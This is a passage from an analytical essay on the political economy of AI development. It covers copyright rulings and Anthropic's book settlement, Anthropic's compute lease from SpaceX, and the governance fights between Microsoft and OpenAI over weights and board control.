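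The Third Circuit also counted lost potential licence fees as harm to Thomson Reuters. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds this hard to reconcile with the Californian rulings. Chhabria had called such reasoning circular, because a developer owes a fee only if its copying is not fair use, so a court that counts the missing fee as harm has already assumed that the copying was not fair use. The Third Circuit did not address this objection. It did distinguish ROSS's search engine from models that generate new text, and Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* concludes that the question remains open for those models. The main pending case is against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), an automated summary, found no ruling by 5 November on OpenAI's request to have its training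 on news articles declared fair use.

European courts have disagreed about whether weights can themselves be copies of the training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled against Getty Images in its claim that the weights of Stability AI's image generator were an infringing copy, because the weights did not store the photographs. A week later, in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, and that the lyrics' presence in the weights was unlawful copying. This disagreement could affect who controls a model, because if the weights contain a copy of someone's work, that person may be able to ask a court to stop the developer from distributing them.

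### Data as capital

Jathan Sadowski argues in *When Data Is Capital* (2019) that companies accumulate data much as they accumulate money. They can profit from data in many ways, some of them unknown when they collect it, so they gather and keep as much as they can. He adds that they often take data with little regard for consent or compensation. If he is right, a developer will probably treat a settlement as a cost of acquiring data and keep collecting.

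Anthropic accumulated books whether or not it would train on them. It planned to "store everything forever" and saw "no compelling reason to delete a book". When piracy became a legal risk, it changed how it acquired books and kept building the library. The settlement requires it to destroy the pirated files, but not the scans of printed books. Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, the company was liable for accumulating the stockpile, not for the training.

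A Marxist would object that size alone does not make a stock of books capital. Nick Srnicek, in *Platform Capitalism* (2017), treats data as a raw material that companies extract from people's activities. Others regard data as a by-product, like the record of a purchase. On this view, data become capital only when an owner invests them in production for profit. Marx also distinguished the capitalist, who keeps putting money back into circulation, from the miser, who hoards it, and "accumulation for its own sake" sounds more like what the miser does.

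The objection is right about the definition, but it is weaker against Sadowski's description. Anthropic acquired the books to improve a product it sells, which is investment in Marx's sense, and the files that engineers never used were cheap to keep in case they became useful. Books are not a by-product either, because their authors wrote them deliberately and usually to sell, but they can still fit Marx's category of raw material. He classed a thing as a product or a raw material by its place in the process, so a finished novel can be raw material for a model just as yarn is for a weaver.

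### Data as labour

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and others, criticises treating data as a by-product that companies may collect for free. It argues that companies should treat data as the product of people's work and pay for it, partly because AI may take over other paid work. A few large companies buy most data and can keep the price near zero, so the paper suggests that suppliers form something like a union.

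The evidence that Anthropic would otherwise have had to pay staff writers supports the authors' case, because it means the books replaced hired labour. But the settlement does not resemble a wage. It pays the same for a short novel as for a history that took ten years to write, and the same whether engineers used the book or ignored it. Publishers get part of the money, although they may not have written any of the book. AI Central's *Just Take the Cash* points out that the payment also does not depend on what a model earns after release.

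Authors would do badly if they negotiated one by one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a collection of n books adds $100 million × ln(n) to a model's value, so each doubling of the collection adds about $69 million. A collection of 500,000 books then adds about $1.3 billion, or an average of $2,600 per book, but removing any one book reduces the value by only $200. A developer would therefore offer a single author at most $200, whereas a union that could withhold all the books could ask for far more. The class action was similarly collective, which helps explain why authors who could hardly have sued alone obtained $3,000 per work.

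If training is a fair use and second-hand copies are on sale, a strike by authors would not deprive Anthropic of any existing book, because they would have no legal right to withhold it. The labour account also fits poorly because authors wrote their books for readers, who had often already paid for them. Anthropic did not employ the authors or direct their work, so there was no wage relation of the kind Marx described. The account applies much better to people developers hire to write examples or rate answers.

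### Data as enclosed land

Under enclosure, English landowners fenced off land that villagers had used in common. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias make a related comparison with colonialism, arguing that companies treat the records of human life as there for the taking, as colonisers treated land. They compare the terms that users must accept online with the Requerimiento, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read aloud, in Spanish, to people who couldn't understand it. Writers influenced by the geographer David Harvey call such taking "accumulation by dispossession".

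On this view, a settlement should legitimise the taking without reversing it. The settlement with Anthropic partly did that. The authors received money, and Anthropic kept its models and may go on training on lawfully acquired copies. But Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files, and the authors kept their copyrights.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to what the victims lost. A villager who lost grazing land could no longer feed a cow there and might have to find paid work. Brenner and Wood thought market dependence began with this kind of loss. The authors still had their books after Anthropic copied them, and they already depended on selling books. Something equivalent to enclosure could still happen if machine-written books take so many readers that authors can't earn a living. Alsup assumed such competition would come but thought it legally irrelevant. Chhabria thought it could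 decide a case, but the authors in his case had not offered meaningful evidence of it.

In *The Second Enclosure Movement* (2003), the legal scholar James Boyle used the enclosure metaphor in almost the opposite way. He argued that expanding intellectual property rights was fencing off ideas that had been free to all. On that view, a fair use ruling keeps part of the commons open. But Anthropic can train on the commons and keep the resulting weights secret, with no duty to share in return.

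### Data as a commons

Pieter Verdegem proposes joint ownership and governance in *Dismantling AI Capitalism* (2022). He regards AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and argues that a few companies dominate it because they control the data, computing capacity and skilled staff. He reasons that if data come from society as a whole, society should help decide what they are used for. Others use the same premise to argue for a public dividend.

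Elinor Ostrom studied shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems in *Governing the Commons* (1990) and found that the commons that lasted had clear membership, rules that members could change, and ways to settle disputes and punish rule-breakers. The Anthropic class had a few of these features: an exact list of works, a rule for dividing the fund, and a special master (a court-appointed neutral) to resolve disagreements. But its members shared only the money, and the arrangement will end when the administrator has distributed it. They could claim, object or leave, and they had no vote on how anyone uses their books, as one would expect from Verdegem's account of a settlement between private owners.

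Joint governance also has problems. Ostrom's communities protected resources that overuse could destroy, but a million models can learn from a novel without damaging it, so members have less reason to accept common rules. It is also unclear who would belong to a commons of English-language writing, and a large membership might vote for the highest fee and ignore safety.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, shows that the idea can work on a smaller scale. Karen Hao reports in *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) that about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori speech for Te Hiku in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition, and shares the data only with organisations that agree to respect Māori values, stay within the speakers' consent and pass the benefits back to Māori people. It can insist on these conditions because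 few comparable recordings exist, whereas Anthropic could replace a pirated novel with a second-hand copy.

### Whether suppliers get a say

Bartz called the settlement an "important first step toward accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors*, 2026). Brittany Newell, whose first novel was on the list, told Farrell that the piracy bothered her less than AI in general, including its effects on San Francisco and the environment (*Anthropic literary piracy settlement finalized*, 2026). Several class members asked the court for licensing schemes, for Claude to credit its sources, for an end to training on scanned books, or for the deletion of models. Martínez-Olguín ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. The settlement does not require Anthropic to test a model, restrict its uses or withdraw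 it.

Some suppliers have obtained more by contract:

- In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 per title for a three-year training licence to a technology company. Authors could refuse, and the licence limited how much of a book's text the model could reproduce.
- The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with film and television companies prevents them from requiring writers to use AI. The guild also reserved the right to argue that training on its members' scripts breaches the agreement.
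- Under the actors' union SAG-AFTRA's 2025 agreement with video game companies, performers can suspend their consent to new material made with digital replicas of them during a strike.
- When Warner Music settled with the song generator Suno in November 2025, Suno announced that it would introduce licensed models in 2026 and then retire its existing ones.

Of these, Suno's commitment to retire models comes closest to a safety decision, but Suno made it because of copyright. The performers' right is unusual because they can withdraw consent after giving it, but it covers only replicas of particular people and does not affect the rest of a model. In each case the suppliers had something the company could not easily get elsewhere, such as an actor's voice, or could cause it serious legal trouble.

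The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, compiled a large training dataset called Dolma and released it in 2023 under a licence written with dangerous uses in mind. The licence barred the use of Dolma for military weapons and surveillance, but in 2024 the institute switched to a standard licence without those restrictions. Most of the text came from the web, and the people who wrote it did not make either decision.

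The deletion that some authors requested has a precedent. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete models it had developed from users' photographs, because it had misled users about its practices. The users had no power to demand this themselves. An author could ask a court for a similar order, but would first need a ruling that the training, or the model itself, was unlawful.

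## Anthropic's lease of the Colossus data centres: compute as capital and as rented property

A developer needs chips for as long as it trains or runs models, and the supplier of rented chips can take them back, whereas Anthropic needed nothing more from a book's author once it had scanned the book. In May 2026 Anthropic began renting chips from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed his AI company, xAI. SpaceX therefore owns both Grok, a chatbot that competes with Claude, and a large part of the equipment on which Claude runs.

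### The terms of the lease

Anthropic's 6 May announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, describes an agreement to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. The price appeared two weeks later in SpaceX's prospectus, the document a company gives to potential buyers of its shares. According to the passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, and either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. By then the deal also covered part of a newer site, Colossus 2, and about 325,000 chips in all.

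Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a severe shortage of compute, while SpaceX had unused chips and wanted revenue to show investors before it sold shares. SpaceX's AI business had made an operating loss of $2.469 billion in one quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Colossus 1 may have been free for two reasons. Musk said that xAI had moved its training to Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, says that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

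In late May Musk denied that SpaceX had committed itself for years. He called the deal a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel on 90 days' notice, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it "might need it back", as quoted in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. On 1 June SpaceX amended its prospectus to say that either party could give notice after the first three months, as Malik (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Taken literally, Musk's version would have guaranteed Anthropic about nine months and the prospectus only six. But he may have been describing the earliest possible end of the lease, since three months plus 90 days' notice is roughly 180 days.

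The companies have since enlarged the deal. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares SpaceX's June prospectus with the one that Anthropic filed in October for its own share sale:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total over the full term | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
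| Earliest date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

Anthropic repeated these terms in an amended filing of 10 November and expected to have all the capacity in December. On 18 November Musk said Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, nearly six times SpaceX's total of 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September. Neither company has announced such an order, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*.

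### What 90 days' notice means

Because of the notice clause, Anthropic is not committed to paying most of the headline sum. Under the June terms, it could have left after six months, having paid at most $7.5 billion of the $45 billion or so. Under the October terms, if one side gave notice at the first opportunity, both agreements would end by the end of May 2027. Anthropic would then have paid less than $19 billion from December onwards (six months at $3.1 billion), against a maximum of $120.5 billion. Rent for the 90-day notice period alone is about $9.2 billion.

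Losing the chips would hurt Anthropic more than losing 90 days' rent would hurt SpaceX. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on short-term contracts, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but SpaceX reported that an unnamed customer accounted for 34.5 per cent of its revenue, also about $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. If the two sums are the same payments, SpaceX supplied about half of Anthropic's compute by cost. Its share of capacity would be smaller, because Anthropic says short-term compute costs significantly more than the same compute under a multi-year contract. If short-term compute cost 50 per cent more, SpaceX's share of capacity would be about 41 per cent.

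Anthropic could not build a replacement for that capacity in 90 days, and a shortage makes it hard to buy elsewhere. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its other facilities might not be able to make up for the loss of a large one. It has firm orders with other suppliers, but a further $213.8 billion of its commitments can still be terminated or depend on conditions such as a supplier finding finance. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that sum after September 2027, and SpaceX can give notice well before then.

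SpaceX can use the notice clause to bargain without invoking it. Suppose that replacement chips would arrive six months after notice, leaving Anthropic without them for three. In the third quarter Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, so $3.1 billion of compute a month corresponds to roughly $5.3 billion of revenue. Three months without the chips would put about $16 billion of revenue at risk and save $9.3 billion in rent, a net loss of nearly $7 billion. Anthropic would do better to accept a 15 per cent rent increase for a year, which would cost $5.6 billion. It might also accept a non-financial condition, such as a limit on how it used the chips. The estimate is crude, since some of the compute is for research and brings in no revenue yet, but SpaceX doesn't need an exact figure to know that Anthropic can't easily leave.

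The clause is the same for both companies, and the leverage it gives depends on which of them could more easily find another partner. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily let the capacity to other customers because of the shortage. Google has already agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, according to CNA's *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO*. But SpaceX would be reluctant to evict a tenant that provides a third of its revenue. If the shortage ended, Anthropic would have the advantage and could threaten to leave unless SpaceX lowered the rent. Anthropic has said that it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available.

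### The right to "reclaim the compute"

Musk wrote on X, as quoted by Willison, that he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic to learn how they ensured that Claude was good for humanity, and had been impressed. He added that SpaceX also reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) called this a kill-switch clause, but did not find it in the press release and could not tell whether it was in the contract. Euronews (2026) could not confirm it either.

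Nothing published since then settles the matter. SpaceX argued to the SEC that it did not have to file the agreements, so outsiders have had to rely on the two companies' summaries. Reports on those summaries describe the 90-day notice but mention no clause about humanity. eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* reports that when someone on X suggested in July that Musk could cripple Anthropic by withholding compute, he replied "That's not my style".

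There is also no sign that SpaceX has tried to use such a right. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic's prospectus cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of the unintended results of giving AI autonomy. SpaceX still more than doubled the size of the lease between May and October. That doesn't prove much, because Musk never said what would count as harm to humanity or who would judge it.

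A real clause of this kind would matter mainly because it would let SpaceX take the chips back at once in an emergency. SpaceX can already end the lease for any reason, but only after the initial period and then only after another 90 days, during which a dangerous model could keep running. Without the clause, SpaceX could still disconnect the machines, since they are in its buildings, but it would breach the contract and Anthropic could sue.

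### Machinery as fixed capital

In Marx's account, machinery is fixed capital and passes its value to the product a portion at a time, much as accountants spread the cost of a server over its useful life. Raw materials and fuel pass on their whole value at once. He thought a machine could pass on only the value it already had, since in his theory only human labour creates new value. An owner whose machines are better than competitors' may still make a larger profit by producing more cheaply and selling at the usual price.

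Suppose a chip, with its share of the server, costs $50,000, lasts five years and is used to answer a million questions a year. It passes on $10,000 of its value each year, or one cent per answer. After two years, $30,000 of that value remains.

Now suppose a manufacturer brings out a chip that does the same work for $25,000. Competitors who buy it need to recover only half a cent per answer, and they push the price down. The old chip has three years left but can now pass on only $5,000 a year, so its remaining value falls from $30,000 to $15,000 although nothing in it has worn out. Marx called this loss moral depreciation, meaning obsolescence. He held that a machine's value depends on what it would cost to replace now, whatever its owner paid.

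He concluded that owners will run new machines day and night to recover their value before better ones arrive. In his time this lengthened the working day. A data centre has few workers whose hours could be extended, but its owner has the same reason to avoid idle capacity. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that Musk has warned SpaceX's engineers they can be fired for wasting chips and has remarked that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI.

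Marx described obsolescence as a better machine lowering the value of every older one. Colossus 1 does not quite fit that description. If Bloomberg's account is right, its chips had become awkward to use with chips at other sites for training Grok, but remained valuable to a company that wanted to serve customers. Their owner recovered their value by renting them out. This supports the technology companies' argument that old chips can move to less demanding work, though only for as long as demand exceeds supply.

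### AI as a general condition of production

Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff extend Marx's theory to AI in *Inhuman Power* (2019). They treat the narrow AI systems of their day much as Marx treated looms, as fixed capital that employers use to replace workers or direct them more closely. They then suggest that AI could become one of what Marx called the general conditions of production, such as the roads, canals and telegraphs that every factory needs but no single factory owns. If AI became a "means of cognition" on which all businesses relied, its suppliers would have power over the whole economy.

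The lease supports part of this. Colossus 1 began as equipment for one company's product, and within two years SpaceX was renting it to a competitor. But anyone who pays the toll can use a road, whereas Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 for itself, more like a manufacturer renting a factory. The comparison with roads works better for the large cloud services, which sell small amounts of computing to millions of businesses, or for Claude, which companies in many industries use.

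*Inhuman Power* also considers an AI that could do any work a person can. Marx distinguished people from machines partly because people can turn to whatever task is needed. The book argues that a sufficiently general AI could do this too, so it might create new value as workers do, and capitalism might then continue without human workers. Other Marxists would object that a model cannot exchange its capacity to work for a wage, because a company owns it outright, as a farmer owns an ox. The accounts of SpaceX and Anthropic could not settle this, because they record prices, and both theories are compatible with the same prices.

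### Profit or rent

SpaceX houses, powers and repairs the chips that Anthropic uses, but doesn't make anything with them. It collects $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Some writers on the left think this kind of income has become so important that the economy is no longer capitalist.

The economist Yanis Varoufakis makes the boldest version of the argument in *Technofeudalism* (2023), claiming that platforms such as Amazon's have replaced markets with private domains and that rent has replaced profit as the main force driving the economy. He calls ordinary businesses "vassal capitalists" because they must pay the platform's owner to reach their customers. The economist Cédric Durand argues in *How Silicon Valley Unleashed Techno-Feudalism* (first published in French in 2020) that the dominant companies gain more from controlling data and software that others depend on than from producing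 goods. He compares users' dependence to that of peasants tied to an estate.

Evgeny Morozov replied in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022) that these companies behave like capitalists, investing enormous sums, developing products and competing with one another. He adds that capitalists have always used power and dispossession alongside the market, so finding these in the technology industry does not show that capitalism has ended. In *Rentier Capitalism* (2020), the geographer Brett Christophers similarly describes an economy that is capitalist even though rent is widespread.

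On Varoufakis's account, Anthropic looks like a vassal. It needs equipment that few others can offer, it pays a high price for it, and Musk has said publicly that he may take it back if he disapproves of what Anthropic's AI does. Durand could point to how hard it would be for Anthropic to leave. But neither writer designed his theory for a lease like this one. Varoufakis is mainly concerned with systems that steer people's behaviour and decide what they see, which describes a shopping site or a chatbot better than a data centre. Durand stresses intangible assets, whereas Colossus is a tangible one.

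Morozov's side can point out that SpaceX's AI division invested $16.44 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $7.56 billion, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. A medieval lord could collect dues for generations without improving anything, but SpaceX has to keep buying chips or it will soon be offering tenants obsolete ones. The division's operating profit was only $431 million, which is low for a landlord living off rents, although that figure is after the cost of developing Grok.

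SpaceX's AI division brought in 51.9 per cent of the company's revenue in the third quarter, but it sells Grok and the programming assistant Cursor as well as renting out compute. Udinmwen therefore seems to overstate the rental income in writing that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, which would favour the feudal reading.

The monthly payment is probably a mixture of profit and rent. At the June price, SpaceX received about $46,000 a year for each of the 325,000 chips. Using the invented chip from earlier, and guessing at the other costs, the money could divide as follows:

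| Part of the yearly payment | Per chip |
|---|---|
| Value the chip loses in a year | $10,000 |
| Electricity, staff, repairs and building | $5,000 |
| Ordinary profit, at 10 per cent of the chip's price | $5,000 |
| Remainder, due to scarcity | $26,000 |

SpaceX would receive the first $20,000 even if chips were plentiful. The remainder is rent, because SpaceX gets it only while others can't obtain enough chips. The economist Alfred Marshall called this kind of income quasi-rent. Land earns rent indefinitely because nobody can make more of it. Manufacturers can make more chips, however, and competition should then drive the price down towards $20,000. By this reasoning, Varoufakis and Durand are right that the lease contains rent, but the rent may not last.

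The size of the scarcity payment is unknown. Short contracts normally have a higher rate than long ones because the owner risks having no tenant when they end, so some of the higher price that Anthropic pays for short-term compute could be for flexibility. But by Musk's account SpaceX wanted the short term, and customers don't usually pay extra for a short term that the supplier asked for. This suggests that the shortage explains a good part of the price.

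Paying rent to a landlord is not in itself feudal, as Brenner's history of English farming shows. Many English peasants had customary rights that kept their dues low. The tenant farmers who replaced many of them held leases, and when a lease ran out the landlord could let the land to the highest bidder. Brenner and Wood saw the beginnings of agrarian capitalism in these tenants' dependence on the market to keep their land. Anthropic is in much the same position, since it employs workers, sells in a competitive market, and must earn enough to renew a short lease against other bidders.

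How the payments affect a pause matters more for safety than whether the system is called feudal. If SpaceX stopped training Grok because of a danger, it could rent out the idle chips. If Anthropic stopped work on the chips it rents from SpaceX, it would still owe $3.1 billion a month until it could leave the contract. It could reduce the loss by switching chips from training to serving customers, unless the model already in service was the dangerous one.

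### Which safety decisions the owner of the chips can take

The strongest measure SpaceX could take is to cut off Anthropic's access to Colossus. That would reduce how much Anthropic could train and how many customers it could serve, but it wouldn't take any particular model out of use. Anthropic would keep the weights, could run them on chips from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or the cloud company CoreWeave, and would decide which work to drop. If SpaceX acted because it feared a model that was still in training, Anthropic could continue the training elsewhere and let its paying customers wait. Stopping Anthropic entirely would require all its main suppliers to act together, or a government to compel them.

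Rationing is a milder form of the same power. An owner can supply fewer chips than the tenant wants, deliver them later, or decline to renew part of a contract. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that large cloud companies, which sell their own models, could favour those models in pricing or access to compute. That motive would be commercial, but a supplier that competes with its tenant can present a commercial decision as a safety decision. If the contract allows termination without a reason, outsiders may never find out which it was. The rent also gives the supplier a reason to ignore a real danger, because the tenant pays so well.

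An owner can also demand assurances before it provides the chips. Musk says he did this informally when he met Anthropic's staff. A contract could go further and require a developer to report its largest training runs or share the results of outside tests. Lennart Heim and colleagues propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that compute providers verify who their customers are, keep records of heavy use, and sometimes enforce rules. They want governments to set those rules, partly because a provider that imposed them alone could lose customers to a less demanding one. That risk is small while chips are scarce, so a supplier such as SpaceX, or Microsoft in its dealings with OpenAI, can ask a lot of its customers.

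Supplying compute does not give a company the right to inspect the model that runs on it. Tesla Mag reports that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic still owns its content, models and associated data. The operator of a data centre can see how many chips are running, how much electricity they draw and how much data moves between them. From this it can often tell training from ordinary use, but not whether a model will deceive its users or help someone make a weapon. Someone with physical access to the machines might try to copy the weights, but that would breach the contract, and encryption can make it difficult.

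SpaceX has no say over how Anthropic trains the model. Anthropic chooses the data, the behaviour to reward, and the tests a model must pass before release. If Anthropic left out an important test, SpaceX could object or refuse to renew the lease, but could not run the test itself without access to the model.

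## Microsoft and OpenAI: who controls the weights and who controls the company

SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic but has no right to use its models. Microsoft, by contrast, has a licence until 2032 to the models of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Since 2019 it has also invested in OpenAI, supplied most of its computing capacity and sold its models through the cloud service Azure. But a non-profit organisation, not Microsoft, appoints OpenAI's directors, and its board once dismissed OpenAI's chief executive without asking Microsoft.

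### Residual control rights

Economists use the property-rights theory of the firm to explain what ownership adds to a contract. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out the theory in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), and Hart and John Moore extended it in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). It starts from the fact that no contract covers everything. A developer and its cloud supplier can agree on prices and delivery dates, but they can't foresee everything a future model will be able to do, and a court could not verify some of the events they might want the contract to cover. Grossman and Hart define ownership as holding the residual control right, the power to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

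In the theory, ownership matters because it affects who is willing to invest. Suppose a developer could spend $6 billion improving a model, making it worth $10 billion more to the developer and its cloud partner together. They can't agree in advance how to divide the gain, so they bargain over it afterwards. If the partner owns the weights, the developer has nothing to offer anyone else, and an equal split gives it $5 billion. It would lose $1 billion, so it doesn't invest. If the developer owns the weights and could earn $8 billion with a different partner, it can insist on that $8 billion plus half of the remaining $2 billion. The total of $9 billion makes the investment worthwhile. Under this theory, the party whose investment matters most should therefore own the asset.

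Hart and Moore add that owning equipment gives the owner power over the workers who need it, because the owner can shut them out. But when workers leave, the owner can't keep their knowledge.

### A release that harms outsiders

The theory is about what is best for the parties to the contract, but safety decisions also affect people who never signed one. Suppose releasing a model would bring its owner $10 million and cost outsiders $15 million, and no contract or law covers the release. The owner releases the model, and society as a whole is $5 million worse off.

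Bargaining could prevent this. If the outsiders paid the owner 12 to keep the model private, the owner would have 12 instead of 10, and the outsiders would lose 12 instead of 15. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people will reach such agreements whenever bargaining costs nothing, whoever has the right to decide. If the outsiders had the right to forbid the release, the owner would have to pay them at least 15 for permission, which it would not do for a gain of 10. The model stays private in both cases, and who has the right only determines who bears the cost.

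But suppose the 15 is a loss of one dollar each for 15 million people. Each of them would rather let the others pay, many don't know they are at risk, and organising them would cost more than they stand to lose. Paying companies for restraint also gives them a reason to develop more dangerous models so that they can be paid to hold those back. A business partner that stood to lose 15 would not need to organise anyone and already negotiates with the owner, so bargaining protects Microsoft much better than it protects the public.

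The law could instead make the owner pay for the harm, but that works only if the owner has enough money. If the expected loss of 15 comes from a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing 1,500, a company with only 500 expects to pay 5 and still releases the model. Anthropic has warned investors that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

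Another remedy is to give the residual right to someone who cares about the outsiders. An owner that counts each dollar of the outsiders' loss as w dollars of its own will release the model only if 10 is more than 15w, so w must be below two thirds. Hart and Luigi Zingales argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that many shareholders care about such harm and that managers should act accordingly. OpenAI and Anthropic went further and gave the power to choose directors to bodies that have no financial claim on the company, or that have a duty ranking above profit.

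### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the company that made ChatGPT. Investors' returns were capped, and OpenAI advised them in writing to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had no seat on the board. On 17 November the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's stated reason, in *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023), was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

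The directors were legally entitled to do this, and as long as they stayed in office they controlled the company that owned the weights. Other people had things that the company needed:

| Party | What it had | What it could threaten |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Legal control of the company and its weights | To keep Altman out, even if the company failed |
| Staff | The knowledge of how to build and run the models | To resign together |
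| Investors | Money for a planned purchase of employees' shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion | To cancel the purchase, or to sue |
| Microsoft | Chips, a licence to the models, and investment it had promised but not yet paid | To hire the staff and continue the work itself |

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced on 20 November that Altman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned, and said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. "We are below them, above them, around them," he said. By 22 November the board had agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were to leave.

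The property-rights theory can explain why the legal owner lost. Suppose OpenAI was worth 100 with its staff and 20 without them, and the staff could produce 70 at Microsoft. Separately, the two sides would get 90, so reuniting adds 10. If they split that gain equally, the staff get 75 and the board 25. Now suppose Microsoft had no licence and no spare chips, so the staff could produce only 10 elsewhere. Reuniting would then add 70, and an equal split of the gain would give the staff 45 and the board 55. The numbers are invented, but they show that the staff's threat to resign was strong because Microsoft could replace the assets that the board could withhold from them.

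A non-profit board might accept a financial loss for the sake of its mission. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could have been true if destroying OpenAI had ended the work. But if nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the work at a company that no non-profit controlled.

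It is doubtful that the dismissal was a safety decision. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and reported in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two accounts are compatible, since a board that can't trust what it hears about safety has a reason to replace the chief executive even if it isn't worried about a particular model. Either way, directors who wanted to stop a release would have faced the same threats.

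### The recapitalisation of October 2025

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider a stated social purpose alongside profit. It removed the cap on returns and gave investors ordinary shares. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, according to Fortune (2025). Its stake was now worth about $135 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

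*Ahead of AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI Redefine Their Partnership* (Mohamed, 2025) reports that the Foundation owns slightly less of the company than Microsoft does but stays in control. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, had made this a condition of not opposing the change.

They also required that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee have the power to demand changes to a model and halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. In the example above, these rules give the decision to people who are supposed to put the outsiders' 15 first. But their independence is limited. Everyone on the Foundation's board, including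 Altman, also joined the company's board, except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. And a committee that halted a lucrative release could face the same threats of resignation as the board did in 2023.

Under the earlier agreement, Microsoft's licence did not extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had defined publicly as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a person. The agreement was an incomplete contract. The parties could not describe reaching AGI precisely enough for a court, so they let OpenAI's board alone decide when the company had done so. Fortune reports that Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

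OpenAI (2025) lists the new terms:

- An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would cover models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods used in development, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
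- Microsoft could develop AGI on its own or with others. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration, limits on compute would apply, set far above the size of the systems then used for training.
- OpenAI would buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute.

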